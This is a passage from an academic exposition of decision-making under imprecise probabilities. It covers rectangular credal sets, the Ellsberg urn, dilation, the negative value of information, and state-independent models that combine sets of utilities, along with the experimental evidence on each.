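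Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if her preferences can be represented by a utility function $u$, a discount factor $\beta$, and a closed, convex and rectangular set of distributions that give every event in the tree a positive probability. In this representation, she updates each distribution in the set at every point and ranks options by their lowest expected discounted utility. Her preferences determine the set and the discount factor uniquely.

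The theorem also determines how this agent must update. For a single distribution, dynamic consistency is a standard argument for Bayes' rule. For sets of distributions, theorists have proposed several updating rules but agreed on none. Given the other axioms, dynamic consistency singles out element-by-element updating, but only together with rectangularity.

The conditional preference axiom is the narrower form of consequentialism that Machina rejected. An agent who still considers the branches she didn't reach could keep the experts' hull and still bet after $a$. The theorem therefore shows what an agent has to believe if she ignores those branches, uses Gamma-maximin and wants to stick to her plans, but it doesn't show that she should ignore them.

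Rectangularity makes it possible to calculate the value of an option one period at a time. Let $V_t$ be its value at time $t$, $c_t$ what she consumes in that period, and $\mathcal{M}_t^{+1}$ her set of distributions over what she will learn next. Then

$$V_t = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_t^{+1}} E_m\big[u(c_t) + \beta V_{t+1}\big].$$

If she is paid only at the end and doesn't discount, this is again the marginal extension, applied one stage at a time. It also gives a way to construct rectangular sets. Any one-step-ahead sets $\mathcal{M}_t^{+1}$ that meet the usual regularity conditions match exactly one rectangular set, which contains every distribution whose one-step-ahead probabilities all lie in the chosen sets.

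In some problems this is a natural way to describe the agent's beliefs. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 in each period. The agent puts the probability of an upward step between $(1-k)/2$ and $(1+k)/2$ in every period, whatever has happened before. If $k = 0.2$, this interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the rectangular set, the lowest probability that the first two steps go in opposite directions is then 0.4, because after either first step, the probability that the second step goes the other way may be as low as 0.4.

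Suppose instead that she thinks the steps are independent and have the same fixed probability $\theta$ of going up, which she can only place between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of opposite steps is then $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is at least 0.48. The one-step intervals are the same as before, but this model is not rectangular, because the probability of going up must be the same after an upward step as after a downward one. Free recombination suits an unknown influence that may change from one period to the next, but it discards information if the influence is constant.

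Evaluating choices recursively, or step by step, also restricts an agent's preferences outside Gamma-maximin. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study a wider class of agents who are sensitive to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They show that if such an agent evaluates consumption over time recursively and satisfies the standard dynamic form of monotonicity, her aversion to ambiguity can't depend on how well off she is overall. They also derive an equation that generalises rectangularity to these agents.

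### Only for one order of learning

A set that is rectangular when the agent learns about $a$ and $b$ first may not be rectangular when she learns $Y$ first. The recombined set from the example is one such set. Its overall probability of $Y=1$ ranges from 0.32 to 0.62. The probability of $a$ lies between 0.16 and 0.6 conditional on $Y=1$, and between 0.4 and 0.8 conditional on $Y=0$. Recombining these parts lowers the minimum probability of $a$ from 0.4 to 0.62 × 0.16 + 0.38 × 0.4, or about 0.25.

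The conflict between plan and choice then returns. Suppose the agent learns $Y$ and then chooses between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 10 if $a$ has happened. Before learning $Y$, she plans to bet whatever its value, because this plan has the highest lower prevision, 4.0. The next best plan, betting only if $Y=0$, has a lower prevision of 3.5. But if she learns that $Y=1$, the lower prevision of the bet falls to 1.6, and she takes the sure 3.

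Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, emphasise that Epstein and Schneider secure consistency only for a given information structure. They quote an objection by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think that a sensible theory of updating should also cover what happens when the information structure changes slightly, not just the cases where the theory works.

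The objection is strong if the credal set is meant to represent the agent's evidence. Her evidence about $a$ doesn't change because someone decides to tell her $Y$ first, so her set shouldn't change either. The objection matters less in the applications Epstein and Schneider have in mind, such as models of financial markets, where the order of learning is fixed and the modeller specifies beliefs about one period at a time. But some trees let the agent choose what to find out first. To guarantee agreement in all of these, her set would have to be rectangular relative to each order. A single distribution meets this condition trivially, but the recombined set in our example doesn't.

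### Maximality and E-admissibility

With the original choice between the bet and a sure 3, maximality gives the same answer in both forms even under the experts' hull. Under every distribution in the set, betting is better than taking the sure 3 after $b$, which eliminates two of the four plans. The other two differ only after $a$. Betting there instead of taking the sure 3 changes the plan's expected value by −0.4 for Expert 1 and by +1.2 for Expert 2, so neither plan beats the other. An agent who chooses on arrival may do either after $a$ and must bet after $b$, which leaves the same two plans. E-admissibility gives the same result, and both rules also give it with the recombined set.

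This agreement is partly luck. If we raise the sure amount after $b$ from 3 to 6 and keep the experts' hull, then on arrival maximality permits both options after $a$ and both after $b$. But at the start it rejects the plan to take the sure amount in both cases, because that plan is worth 4.8 according to Expert 1 and 4.2 according to Expert 2, while betting in both cases is worth 5.0 according to either. No set of permitted branches gives exactly the three plans the agent accepts, so if she chooses step by step, she may end up with the one she rejected.

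Rectangularity removes this problem. Suppose one option is maximal after $a$ and another is maximal after $b$. For any rival to the plan that combines them, some distribution in the set makes the rival's part after $a$ no better than the first option, and some distribution makes its part after $b$ no better than the second. A rectangular set also contains a distribution with both of these conditionals, under which the rival is no better overall, so the combined plan is maximal. The same reasoning works for E-admissibility, with one distribution that makes the option after $a$ best and another that makes the option after $b$ best. In the example, the plan is no longer rejected once the set includes the distribution that combines 0.2 after $a$ with 0.5 after $b$.

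But rectangularity doesn't make either rule subtree perfect, because the agent may still face three options like the walker's, where a small bonus eliminated one option but not the other. In an example that uses the recombined set and again offers a sure 3 after both results, the agent chooses before the first stage whether to sign a contract. The contract pays 3.1 if $a$ happens and gives her the bet on $Y$ if $b$ happens. If she declines, she faces the original tree. The contract is better than the plan to take the sure 3 after $a$ and bet after $b$, since it pays 0.1 more whenever $a$ happens. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore reject that plan at the start and accept only the contract and the plan to bet either way. But if she declines the contract and $a$ happens, both rules allow her to take the sure 3.

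With Gamma-maximin and the same set, she signs the contract because its lower prevision is 3.86, while that of her best alternative is 3.8. If she had declined, she would take the sure 3 after $a$, but she never reaches that choice under her plan.

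## Failures with sets of probabilities: the Ellsberg urn and dilation

An agent with a rectangular set can use Gamma-maximin and still carry out her plans. But such a set must contain every combination of its parts, and her evidence may rule out some of them. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

### The urn in two stages

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, for a prize of 1. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because if red is more probable than black, "red or yellow" must be more probable than "black or yellow".

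Gamma-maximin fits both choices. Suppose the agent has no idea how many of the sixty balls are black. Every distribution in her credal set then gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. In each pair, she chooses the bet whose chances she knows. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

In a two-stage version, the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she receives 1 and has nothing to decide. If it isn't, she bets on red or on black. The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so it is worth 2/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and its lower prevision is only 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls. She therefore plans to bet on black.

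Suppose she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn contains $k$ black balls, the probability of red is now $30/(30+k)$, which falls from 1 to 1/3 as $k$ goes from 0 to 60. The lower prevision is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so she bets on red and breaks her plan.

The plan looked safe because it wins on both black and yellow, and those balls always add up to sixty. If there are few black balls, there are many yellow ones to make up for them. Once yellow has been ruled out, having few black balls makes a bet on black less likely to win.

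The tree has the same structure as Raiffa's version of the Allais choices, with the yellow ball in place of the orange one. If a yellow ball paid nothing, the agent would plan to bet on red and would then do so. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid the conflict in this tree because they allow either bet, both at the start and after the news.

### What recombination does to the known third

To make Gamma-maximin consistent here, the agent would need the recombined set. The probability that the ball isn't yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability of red given that it isn't yellow. If she combines these freely, the overall probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1:

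| The bet wins if the ball is | Probability, original set | Probability, recombined set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 to 1 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 to 8/9 |

The value of 1 for red comes from two incompatible urns. One has sixty black balls and no yellow ones, and the other has no black balls, so every ball that isn't yellow is red.

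With the recombined set, the agent plans to bet on red and follows that plan. But she now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" when she faces them as a single choice, so she no longer makes the second of the two usual Ellsberg choices. She also won't pay more than 1/9 for a bet on red, although she knows that a third of the balls are red.

Epstein and Schneider discuss this case, and their figures show that the agent's switch doesn't depend on complete ignorance. They let the probability of black range only from 1/6 to 1/2. The plan to bet on black is still worth 2/3, against 1/2 for the plan to bet on red. After the news that the ball isn't yellow, the lower prevision is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for black, so the agent switches as before. In the recombined set, the probability of red runs from 1/5 to 5/9, and the plan to bet on red is worth more than the plan to bet on black, 1/2 against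 4/9.

They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. The difficulty arises when people have firm intuitions about bets that depend on more than the next piece of news. "Black or yellow" is such a bet, because the agent first learns only whether the ball is yellow.

Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the set of probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences. The second set may be larger because it also reflects how she reasons backwards through the tree. An agent with the recombined set therefore needn't believe that all the balls might be red. This answers the charge that her beliefs are absurd, but she still gives up the bet on "black or yellow". Choices like that one are a large part of why economists adopted sets of probabilities.

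These failures don't arise if she first learns whether the ball is red. Her original set is rectangular for that order of learning, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3 and the share of black among the remaining balls can be anything from 0 to 1.

### How people choose

Someone with the usual Ellsberg preferences has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency in the two-stage tree. She can give up consequentialism and keep to black, as Machina would advise, or give up dynamic consistency by ignoring the yellow branch and switching to red. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) tested which of these people do.

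In an experiment in Mannheim, 90 people saw a closed bucket of thirty table tennis balls, ten of one colour and twenty of two other colours in unknown proportion. With the colours renamed to match Ellsberg's urn, the subjects chose between bets on red and black, and between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They then made both choices again, supposing that the ball was not yellow. Each winning bet paid €4.

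A subject is dynamically consistent in this experiment if the information leaves both her choices unchanged. She satisfies consequentialism, in the narrower sense of ignoring branches that can no longer occur, if her two choices with the information agree with each other, since a prize for yellow no longer matters. The experimenters dropped six people who had reported no strength of preference for at least one choice. The other 84 divided as follows:

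| Conditions satisfied | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-seeking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 6 | 84 |

Of all subjects, 77 per cent satisfied consequentialism and 32 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency. This comparison is a little unfair, because random answers would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But among subjects who weren't neutral towards ambiguity, the shares were 79 and 12 per cent, so they satisfied consequentialism much more often than chance and dynamic consistency less often. In the published study, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) also reported a stronger result for ambiguity-averse subjects than for the whole sample.

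Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied consequentialism, 83 per cent bet on red once they supposed that the ball was not yellow, as element-by-element updating predicts. The rest bet on black, as an agent would if she kept only the distributions that made "not yellow" most probable, since those have the most black balls.

The subjects in Mannheim only imagined receiving information, but Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam real information in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*. They used a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both halves. Subjects named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card, and won €10 if the drawn card had the colour they had named for it.

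Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many are blue, because any shortage of blue is matched by a surplus of yellow. Naming red both times wins with 66. After choosing, the subjects learned whether the drawn card was odd or even, and chose again. If it was odd, blue could win with as few as 1 or as many as 67 of the 100 odd cards, while red won with 33. An ambiguity-averse subject who ignores the even cards should therefore give up her hedge and switch to red.

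Among subjects who had started with the hedge, seventeen of the ambiguity-averse switched to red and four kept to their plan, while only two of the ambiguity-neutral switched to red.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the whole sample satisfied consequentialism, which they tested by comparing the last choice with a bet on a separate bag, and that 66 per cent were dynamically consistent. The second figure overstates dynamic consistency because it includes many people who chose red both times, a slightly worse bet that they could keep without any conflict. Excluding them lowers the share to 39 per cent overall and to 18 per cent among the ambiguity-averse.

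The subjects didn't know that they would choose a second time, so the experiment can't show what people do when they foresee a change of mind. The stakes were also small, since the hedge was worth only about five cents more than red. Still, in two quite different designs, ambiguity-averse people mostly dropped their plans and responded to what was left. These results don't settle Machina's argument, which was about which choices are permissible rather than which ones people make.

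### Dilation

In the urn example, only one of the two possible answers causes trouble, because learning that the ball was yellow would have ended the agent's uncertainty. In other cases, every possible answer makes her beliefs less precise. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published an early analysis of it in 1993.

Write $\underline{P}(A)$ and $\overline{P}(A)$ for the lowest and highest probabilities of an event $A$ in the credal set. Learning which of $S_1, \dots, S_n$ has occurred dilates the agent's judgement about $A$ if, for every $i$,

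$$\underline{P}(A \mid S_i) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid S_i).$$

For an extreme case, take a fair coin and an independent event $E$ whose probability $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both results tells the agent whether they match, where heads matches $E$ and tails matches its absence. The probability of a match is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ for every $q$, and Bayes' rule gives

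$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = q, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1 - q.$$

Before the announcement, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Afterwards, whichever answer she hears, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

Grünwald and Halpern cite a similar example of Walley's, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two tosses might always agree, for instance, or always differ. The agent gives heads on the second toss a probability of 0.5, but once she has seen the first toss, her probabilities for heads on the second range from 0 to 1.

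These responses make some sense. Once the agent knows that the coin matches $E$, the coin landed heads if and only if $E$ occurred, and she has no idea how probable $E$ is. If she kept her probability of heads at 0.5, she would also have to give $E$ a probability of 0.5, although the announcement gave her no information about how probable $E$ is.

Roger White has used a coin of this kind to argue against sets of probabilities. The agent knows beforehand that her probabilities for heads will spread over the whole interval whatever she hears, so it seems odd that her probability is 0.5 now. One answer is that the two later states differ even though they have the same interval. A distribution that makes heads almost certain after a match makes it almost impossible after a mismatch, and the two values always average to 0.5. The interval alone doesn't show this connection.

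A rectangular set never dilates. Its lowest prior probability of heads is a weighted average of the lowest probabilities after a match and after a mismatch, so those two values cannot both be lower than the prior one. But to make the set in this example rectangular by recombination, the agent would have to let the probability of heads range from 0 to 1 from the outset, even though she knows the coin is fair.

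### Paying to avoid free information

Dilation matters for choice because it can make an agent worse off by her own lights. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. The agent will hear whether the coin matches $E$ and can then buy the ticket or refuse it. She has four plans:

| Plan | Expected gain | Lower prevision |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after either answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buy only after a match | $0.5q - 0.2$ | −0.2 |
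| Buy only after a mismatch | $0.3 - 0.5q$ | −0.2 |
| Refuse after either answer | 0 | 0 |

Under Gamma-maximin, she plans to buy the ticket whatever she hears. But after either answer, the probability of heads may be 0, so buying has a lower prevision of −0.4 and she refuses. She therefore expects to gain 0.1 if she is offered the ticket before the announcement, but gains nothing if she has to hear the announcement first. If she foresees this, she will pay any fee below 0.1 to choose without hearing the answer.

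With a single distribution, this can't happen. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never loses, in expectation, by receiving free information before she chooses. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of options. Then

$$\max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} E(X) = \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(S_i)\, E(X \mid S_i) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(S_i) \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} E(X \mid S_i).$$

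The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after the news. The two are equal if some option is best whatever she learns. Otherwise, if every $S_i$ has positive probability, the right side is greater because she can choose differently in different cases. The theorem assumes that the information is free, that learning it doesn't change the outcomes, and that she will update by Bayes' rule and choose accordingly.

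The first step of the proof, the law of total expectation, can fail under Gamma-maximin because the lower prevision of an option can exceed its nested value. The ticket, for example, has a lower prevision of 0.1 unconditionally and −0.4 after each answer. If the set of probabilities is rectangular, the two values are equal, and the rest of the proof holds with lower previsions in place of expected values. An agent with such a set therefore never pays to avoid the information for which the set is rectangular.

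People often defend Good's conclusion by saying that an agent can always ignore what she learns. The agent with the ticket could do this by following the plan "buy after either answer", but she won't follow it once she has heard the answer. The announcement has negative value only because she can't commit to a plan in advance. An agent who could carry out her best plan in normal form would have no reason to avoid the announcement.

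In later work, Bradley and Steele accept that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. They reply that some decision rules merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence, while others require it, and they prefer the permissive rules. Maximality and E-admissibility are permissive here, since both allow the agent to buy or refuse the ticket after either answer. If she isn't sure that she would buy it, she may think it reasonable to pay a small fee and choose now, but she may also listen and then buy.

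This makes the objection much less serious, since the agent no longer has to act against her own interests, but it doesn't remove the objection altogether. Her beliefs after the announcement don't require her to buy, so she may still refuse in both cases, even though she rejected that plan at the start. Elga's agent is in a similar position after refusing the first bet.

### Do people avoid such information?

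*A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment based on the same effect. The urn contains 21 balls. Five are green with the number 1, five are blue with the number 2, and each of the other eleven is either green with a 3 or blue with a 4. Subjects bet on the low numbers (1 and 2) or the high numbers (3 and 4), and receive €10 if they win and €4 if they lose.

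Before the subject learns anything about the ball, a bet on the high numbers wins with a probability of exactly 11/21. If the subject learns that the ball is green, the probability lies between 0 and 11/16, because five green balls have a 1 and between zero and eleven have a 3. The range is the same if the ball is blue, so learning the colour dilates the probability of winning from a single value to an interval.

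Each subject first bet without knowing the colour. She then bet on a second urn with the same known make-up, after learning the colour of the ball drawn from it. Every payoff on this second bet was 50 cents higher. Finally, she chose which of her two bets to keep. Sixty-two per cent of subjects kept the bet they had made without knowing the colour, although it paid less. These subjects tended to be averse to ambiguity.

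Gamma-maximin predicts this choice. If an agent values each euro equally, a bet on the high numbers in the first urn has a lower prevision of 4 + 6 × 11/21, or about €7.14. Once she knows the colour in the second urn, her best bet is on the low number, whose probability could be as low as 5/16. Even with the extra 50 cents, that bet has a lower prevision of only about €6.38.

The subjects already knew the colour of the ball from the second urn when they made the final choice. This limits what the experiment shows, because they turned down a bet on a ball whose colour they knew, which is not quite the same as asking not to be told the colour. To infer that the information itself had negative value, Kops and Pasichnichenko assume that a subject would have made the same choice for the other colour. The assumption is plausible, since the subjects had the same information about the numbers of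 green and blue balls.

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) reports an experiment closer to the coin example. Subjects bet on a draw from an urn with known chances and receive a message about the draw. Whether the message is true depends on a draw from a separate Ellsberg urn, so its reliability is ambiguous. Under the usual models of updating, the message should dilate subjects' beliefs, so ambiguity-averse subjects should value their bets less than before and ambiguity-seeking subjects should value them more.

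Only the second prediction held. The ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their valuations substantially, but the ambiguity-averse ones didn't change theirs. This is evidence against Gamma-maximin with element-by-element updating as a description of how ambiguity-averse people treat such messages. They may have ignored a message they couldn't interpret, as the best plan in normal form requires the agent with the ticket to do. Epstein and Halevy (2023) point out in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* that people may handle uncertainty about the meaning of information in different ways, and that an observer can't see directly which one they use.

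The two experiments seem to give conflicting results, possibly because they used different types of information. In the published version of *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops find that information has negative value when it prevents hedging against ambiguity. Neither information of ambiguous reliability nor a wish to avoid complexity reproduced the effect. People may find it easier to disregard a message that could be false than a true statement about the colour of the ball.

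### Two games, two kinds of protection

Grünwald and Halpern describe two games that help explain how information can hurt. A bookie picks his distribution before the observation in the first game and after seeing it in the second.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that each game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In every equilibrium of the first game, the agent follows a plan that is best by the minimax rule at the start. In every equilibrium of the second, she makes a choice that is best by the same rule after she updates her set of probabilities.

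With the ticket, the bookie in the first game has to fix $q$ before anyone knows whether the coin matches $E$. If the agent buys whichever answer she hears, she gains 0.1 in expectation, and he can't prevent it. In the second game, he sets $q$ to 0 after a match and to 1 after a mismatch, so heads is impossible either way. Both players hear the announcement, but it is more useful to him.

They also identify cases in which some plan that ignores the observation is among the best. In these cases, the agent's payoff depends only on a variable $Y$, and for each distribution of $Y$ that her set allows, the set also contains a joint distribution that agrees with it on $Y$ and makes the observation independent of $Y$. The ticket meets this condition because heads always has a probability of 0.5, and the announcement is independent of heads when $q = 0.5$. In other problems, such as a variant of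 the Monty Hall puzzle, the best plan neither ignores the observation nor follows from updating on it.

For Ellsberg's urn, the physical facts seem to favour the first game. Someone filled the urn before the draw, and nobody can replace the black balls with yellow ones after the agent has learned that the ball isn't yellow. But most agents, as Grünwald and Halpern say, prepare for the worst simply because the credal set is all they know. Learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't rule out an urn with no black balls. The plan to bet on black was safe in that case only because the bet would also have paid on yellow.

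The order of moves also affects what the agent can learn about the distribution itself. To see this, take an example from Grünwald and Halpern with particular numbers. The agent will observe whether $X$ is 0 or 1 and then predict $Y$. Her set consists of two distributions and their mixtures:

| | Probability of $X=0$ | Probability of $Y=1$ after $X=0$ | Probability of $Y=1$ after $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
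| First distribution | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second distribution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both give $Y=1$ an overall probability of 0.9802, so she starts out almost certain of it. But after either observation, element-by-element updating leaves her with a range of probabilities for $Y=1$ from 0.01 to 0.99.

In this case, the dilation is hard to defend. The observation $X=0$ is 99 times as probable under the first distribution as under the second. If she observes it in the first game, she can conclude that the bookie almost certainly picked the first distribution, and that $Y$ is almost certainly 1. In the second game she can't, because he picks after seeing $X$. The coin example is different because a match has the same probability under every $q$, so she learns nothing from it about which $q$ is right.

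The wide range comes from mixtures that put almost all their weight on one of the two distributions. If the agent's set contained only mixtures that give each distribution a weight of at least 0.1, the probability of $Y=1$ after observing $X=0$ would lie between about 0.91 and 0.99. Her judgement would dilate so little that she would still predict $Y=1$, as planned.

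## Sets of utilities and state independence

Under Gamma-maximin, an agent who knows every probability can still depart from her plans if her tastes are imprecise. Suppose she prefers either a guitar or a bicycle to nothing, but can't rank the two prizes. If she plans to take the guitar when a fair coin lands heads and the bicycle when it lands tails, her doubts about the prizes may offset each other, as the doubts about black and yellow balls did in Ellsberg's urn. Whether they do depends on how one combines her beliefs with her tastes.

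### Beliefs and tastes in one model

Zaffalon and Miranda represent both in a single model. The agent chooses among acts, and an act $f$ gives her a lottery over prizes in each state of the world. We write $f(\omega, x)$ for the probability that she receives prize $x$ in state $\omega$. One prize, $z$, must be the worst, meaning that she prefers every other act to getting $z$ for certain. In the example, $z$ is receiving nothing.

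The probabilities in each state add to one, so the chance of $z$ follows from the chances of the other prizes, and Zaffalon and Miranda leave $z$ out of the description. The difference between two acts is then a list of numbers, one for each state-prize pair, and has the same form as a gamble. They prove that preferences over acts correspond one to one with coherent sets of acceptable gambles on these pairs. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence, but they needn't be complete.

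The numbers can be thought of as lottery tickets. The agent holds tickets for the guitar and tickets for the bicycle, and one winning number will be drawn. Depending on the state, a gamble adds or removes tickets of each kind. If an exchange can only add tickets, anyone should accept it, because it raises the chance of a prize and lowers the chance of $z$.

If her beliefs and tastes are both precise, a single function $\Pi$ represents them. It assigns a non-negative weight to each pair of a state and a prize, and the weights add up to one. The value of an act is

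$$E_\Pi(f) = \sum_{\omega} \sum_{x \ne z} \Pi(\omega, x)\, f(\omega, x), \qquad \Pi(\omega, x) = \Pi(\omega)\, \Pi(x \mid \omega).$$

Here $\Pi(\omega)$ is the probability of the state, and $\Pi(x \mid \omega)$ is the utility of the prize in that state. The utilities in each state add up to one, which only fixes their scale. If the guitar has utility $w$, the bicycle has utility $1-w$. Utilities then behave mathematically like conditional probabilities, but the agent can't update on a prize as it can on the coin landing heads, because a prize is not an event.

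The scale of the utilities matters when tastes depend on the state. Suppose the probability of rain is 1/2 and every prize is worth twice as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather. If we rescale her utilities to add up to one in both states, the factor of two moves into $\Pi(\omega)$, and rain gets a weight of 2/3. She makes the same choices as someone with constant tastes who thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather. To separate beliefs from tastes, we therefore have to assume that tastes don't depend on the state. If we drop both this assumption and completeness, the remaining standard axioms lead to a set of probabilities paired with utilities that may vary between states, as Nau showed in *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006).

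### Two models of the same agent

An agent with imprecise beliefs or tastes has a closed convex set of joint functions, and the lower prevision of an act is its lowest value over the set. Let $\mathcal{M}_\Omega$ be the set of probabilities she allows for the states, and $\mathcal{M}_X$ the set of utility functions she allows for the prizes. Zaffalon and Miranda define state independence as the irrelevance of states to tastes, meaning that learning the state does not change her commitments about lotteries over prizes. Formally, a joint model is state independent if it is at least as informative as the marginal extension built from $\mathcal{M}_\Omega$ and the same set $\mathcal{M}_X$ in every state.

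Several joint models satisfy this definition. The weakest is the marginal extension itself, which allows a different utility function from $\mathcal{M}_X$ in each state:

$$\underline{P}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}_\Omega} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) \min_{u \in \mathcal{M}_X} \sum_{x} u(x) f(\omega, x).$$

The strong product is more informative. The utility function is still unknown, but it is the same in all states:

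$$\underline{P}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}_\Omega,\ u \in \mathcal{M}_X} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) \sum_{x} u(x) f(\omega, x).$$

In our example, let the guitar have weight $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and the bicycle weight $1-w$. Suppose the agent receives the guitar on heads and the bicycle on tails. Under the strong product, the expected utility of this act is $0.5w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5$ for every $w$. In the marginal extension, $w$ can be 0.3 on heads and 0.7 on tails. She then receives the prize she values less on both outcomes, so the lower prevision is 0.3.

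Now let her choose after the coin has landed. She can accept the prize for that side or take a constant option, which gives her the guitar with probability 0.4, the bicycle with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The constant option is worth 0.4 whatever $w$ is. She has four plans:

| Plan | Value, marginal extension | Value, strong product |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar on heads, bicycle on tails | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
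| Guitar on heads, constant on tails | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Constant on heads, bicycle on tails | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Constant on both sides | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the marginal extension, she plans, using Gamma-maximin, to take the constant option on both sides of the coin, and she follows that plan. With the strong product, she plans to accept whichever prize comes up. But once the coin has landed heads, the guitar has a lower prevision of 0.3, so she takes the constant option instead. If it lands tails, she likewise takes the constant option instead of the bicycle. Her choices are therefore worse than her original plan by 0.1 under every utility function in her set.

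Under the marginal extension, maximality and E-admissibility permit all four plans, both at the start and when the agent reaches the later choice. Under the strong product, they reject the last plan at the start but permit the constant option after either result. The agent is then in much the same position as someone who has refused the first of Elga's bets.

In Ellsberg's urn, the news changed the agent's probabilities for the remaining bets. Here the coin toss gives her no information about guitars or bicycles, and her range for $w$ does not change. She changes her mind only because the toss removed half of the hedge.

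The conflict depends on which options are available after the toss. Grünwald and Halpern give a similar example with beliefs, in which two variables are independent under each of two distributions. Recombining parts of the two distributions adds one under which the variables are dependent, so the set isn't rectangular, but the minimax rule still gives the same answer before and after the observation. Their agent has the same actions available whatever she observes, her loss doesn't depend on the observation, and she can randomise. If our agent could choose either prize after either result, she could likewise toss a second coin to choose between them and guarantee a value of 0.5, but she would have to be bound by the result. Otherwise she would want a third toss, as the mother with the treat would if she ignored the past.

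### Which combination is the weakest?

Whether the strong product is dynamically consistent depends on which combination of its marginal and conditional parts counts as the weakest. In Zaffalon and Miranda's view, which one counts as the weakest depends on what the set of functions represents.

They adopt the behavioural reading, on which the set records which exchanges the agent would accept and its members have no meaning of their own. State independence then means only that she would accept the same exchanges of prizes in every state. The marginal extension is the weakest model with this property. The strong product adds a connection between the states that one cannot recover from her beliefs and tastes taken separately, so it isn't dynamically consistent.

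On the sensitivity-analysis reading, one function in the set is the true one, but the agent doesn't know which. If the true utility function is the same in all states, every candidate must be too, which rules out a function with weight 0.3 on heads and 0.7 on tails. The weakest combination is then the strong product, which Zaffalon and Miranda accept as dynamically consistent on this reading.

The right reading depends on whose tastes the utilities represent and what the states are. Suppose the agent is choosing a present for a friend who has definite tastes that she doesn't know. Then there is a true weight $w$ that a coin toss can't change, and the strong product describes her situation correctly. If she is torn between the two prizes herself, there may be no true weight to discover. And if the state is the weather instead of the result of a coin toss, a bicycle may well be worth more in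 one state than in the other. She might still be unable to say more than "between 0.3 and 0.7" for either state, and then nothing justifies linking the two weights.

Even if we call the strong product dynamically consistent, the plan of an agent who uses Gamma-maximin still fails. For sets of probabilities, a consistent model guaranteed consistent behaviour because its parts could be recombined freely, but the strong product prohibits this. When she chooses the present, the failure is real, because she takes the constant option whichever way the toss goes and so gives up 0.1 of her friend's utility for certain. The model is right in that case, so the fault must lie in applying Gamma-maximin afresh after the toss.

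The marginal extension also has an odd consequence when the state is a fair coin. A lottery that gives the guitar or the bicycle with probability 1/2 each, whichever way the coin lands, is worth exactly 0.5. If the prize depends on the coin instead, the agent has the same chance of each prize, but the lower prevision is 0.3. It is hard to see why she should care whether the lottery or the coin determines the prize if she is certain that neither affects what the prizes are worth.

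### Galaabaatar and Karni's axioms

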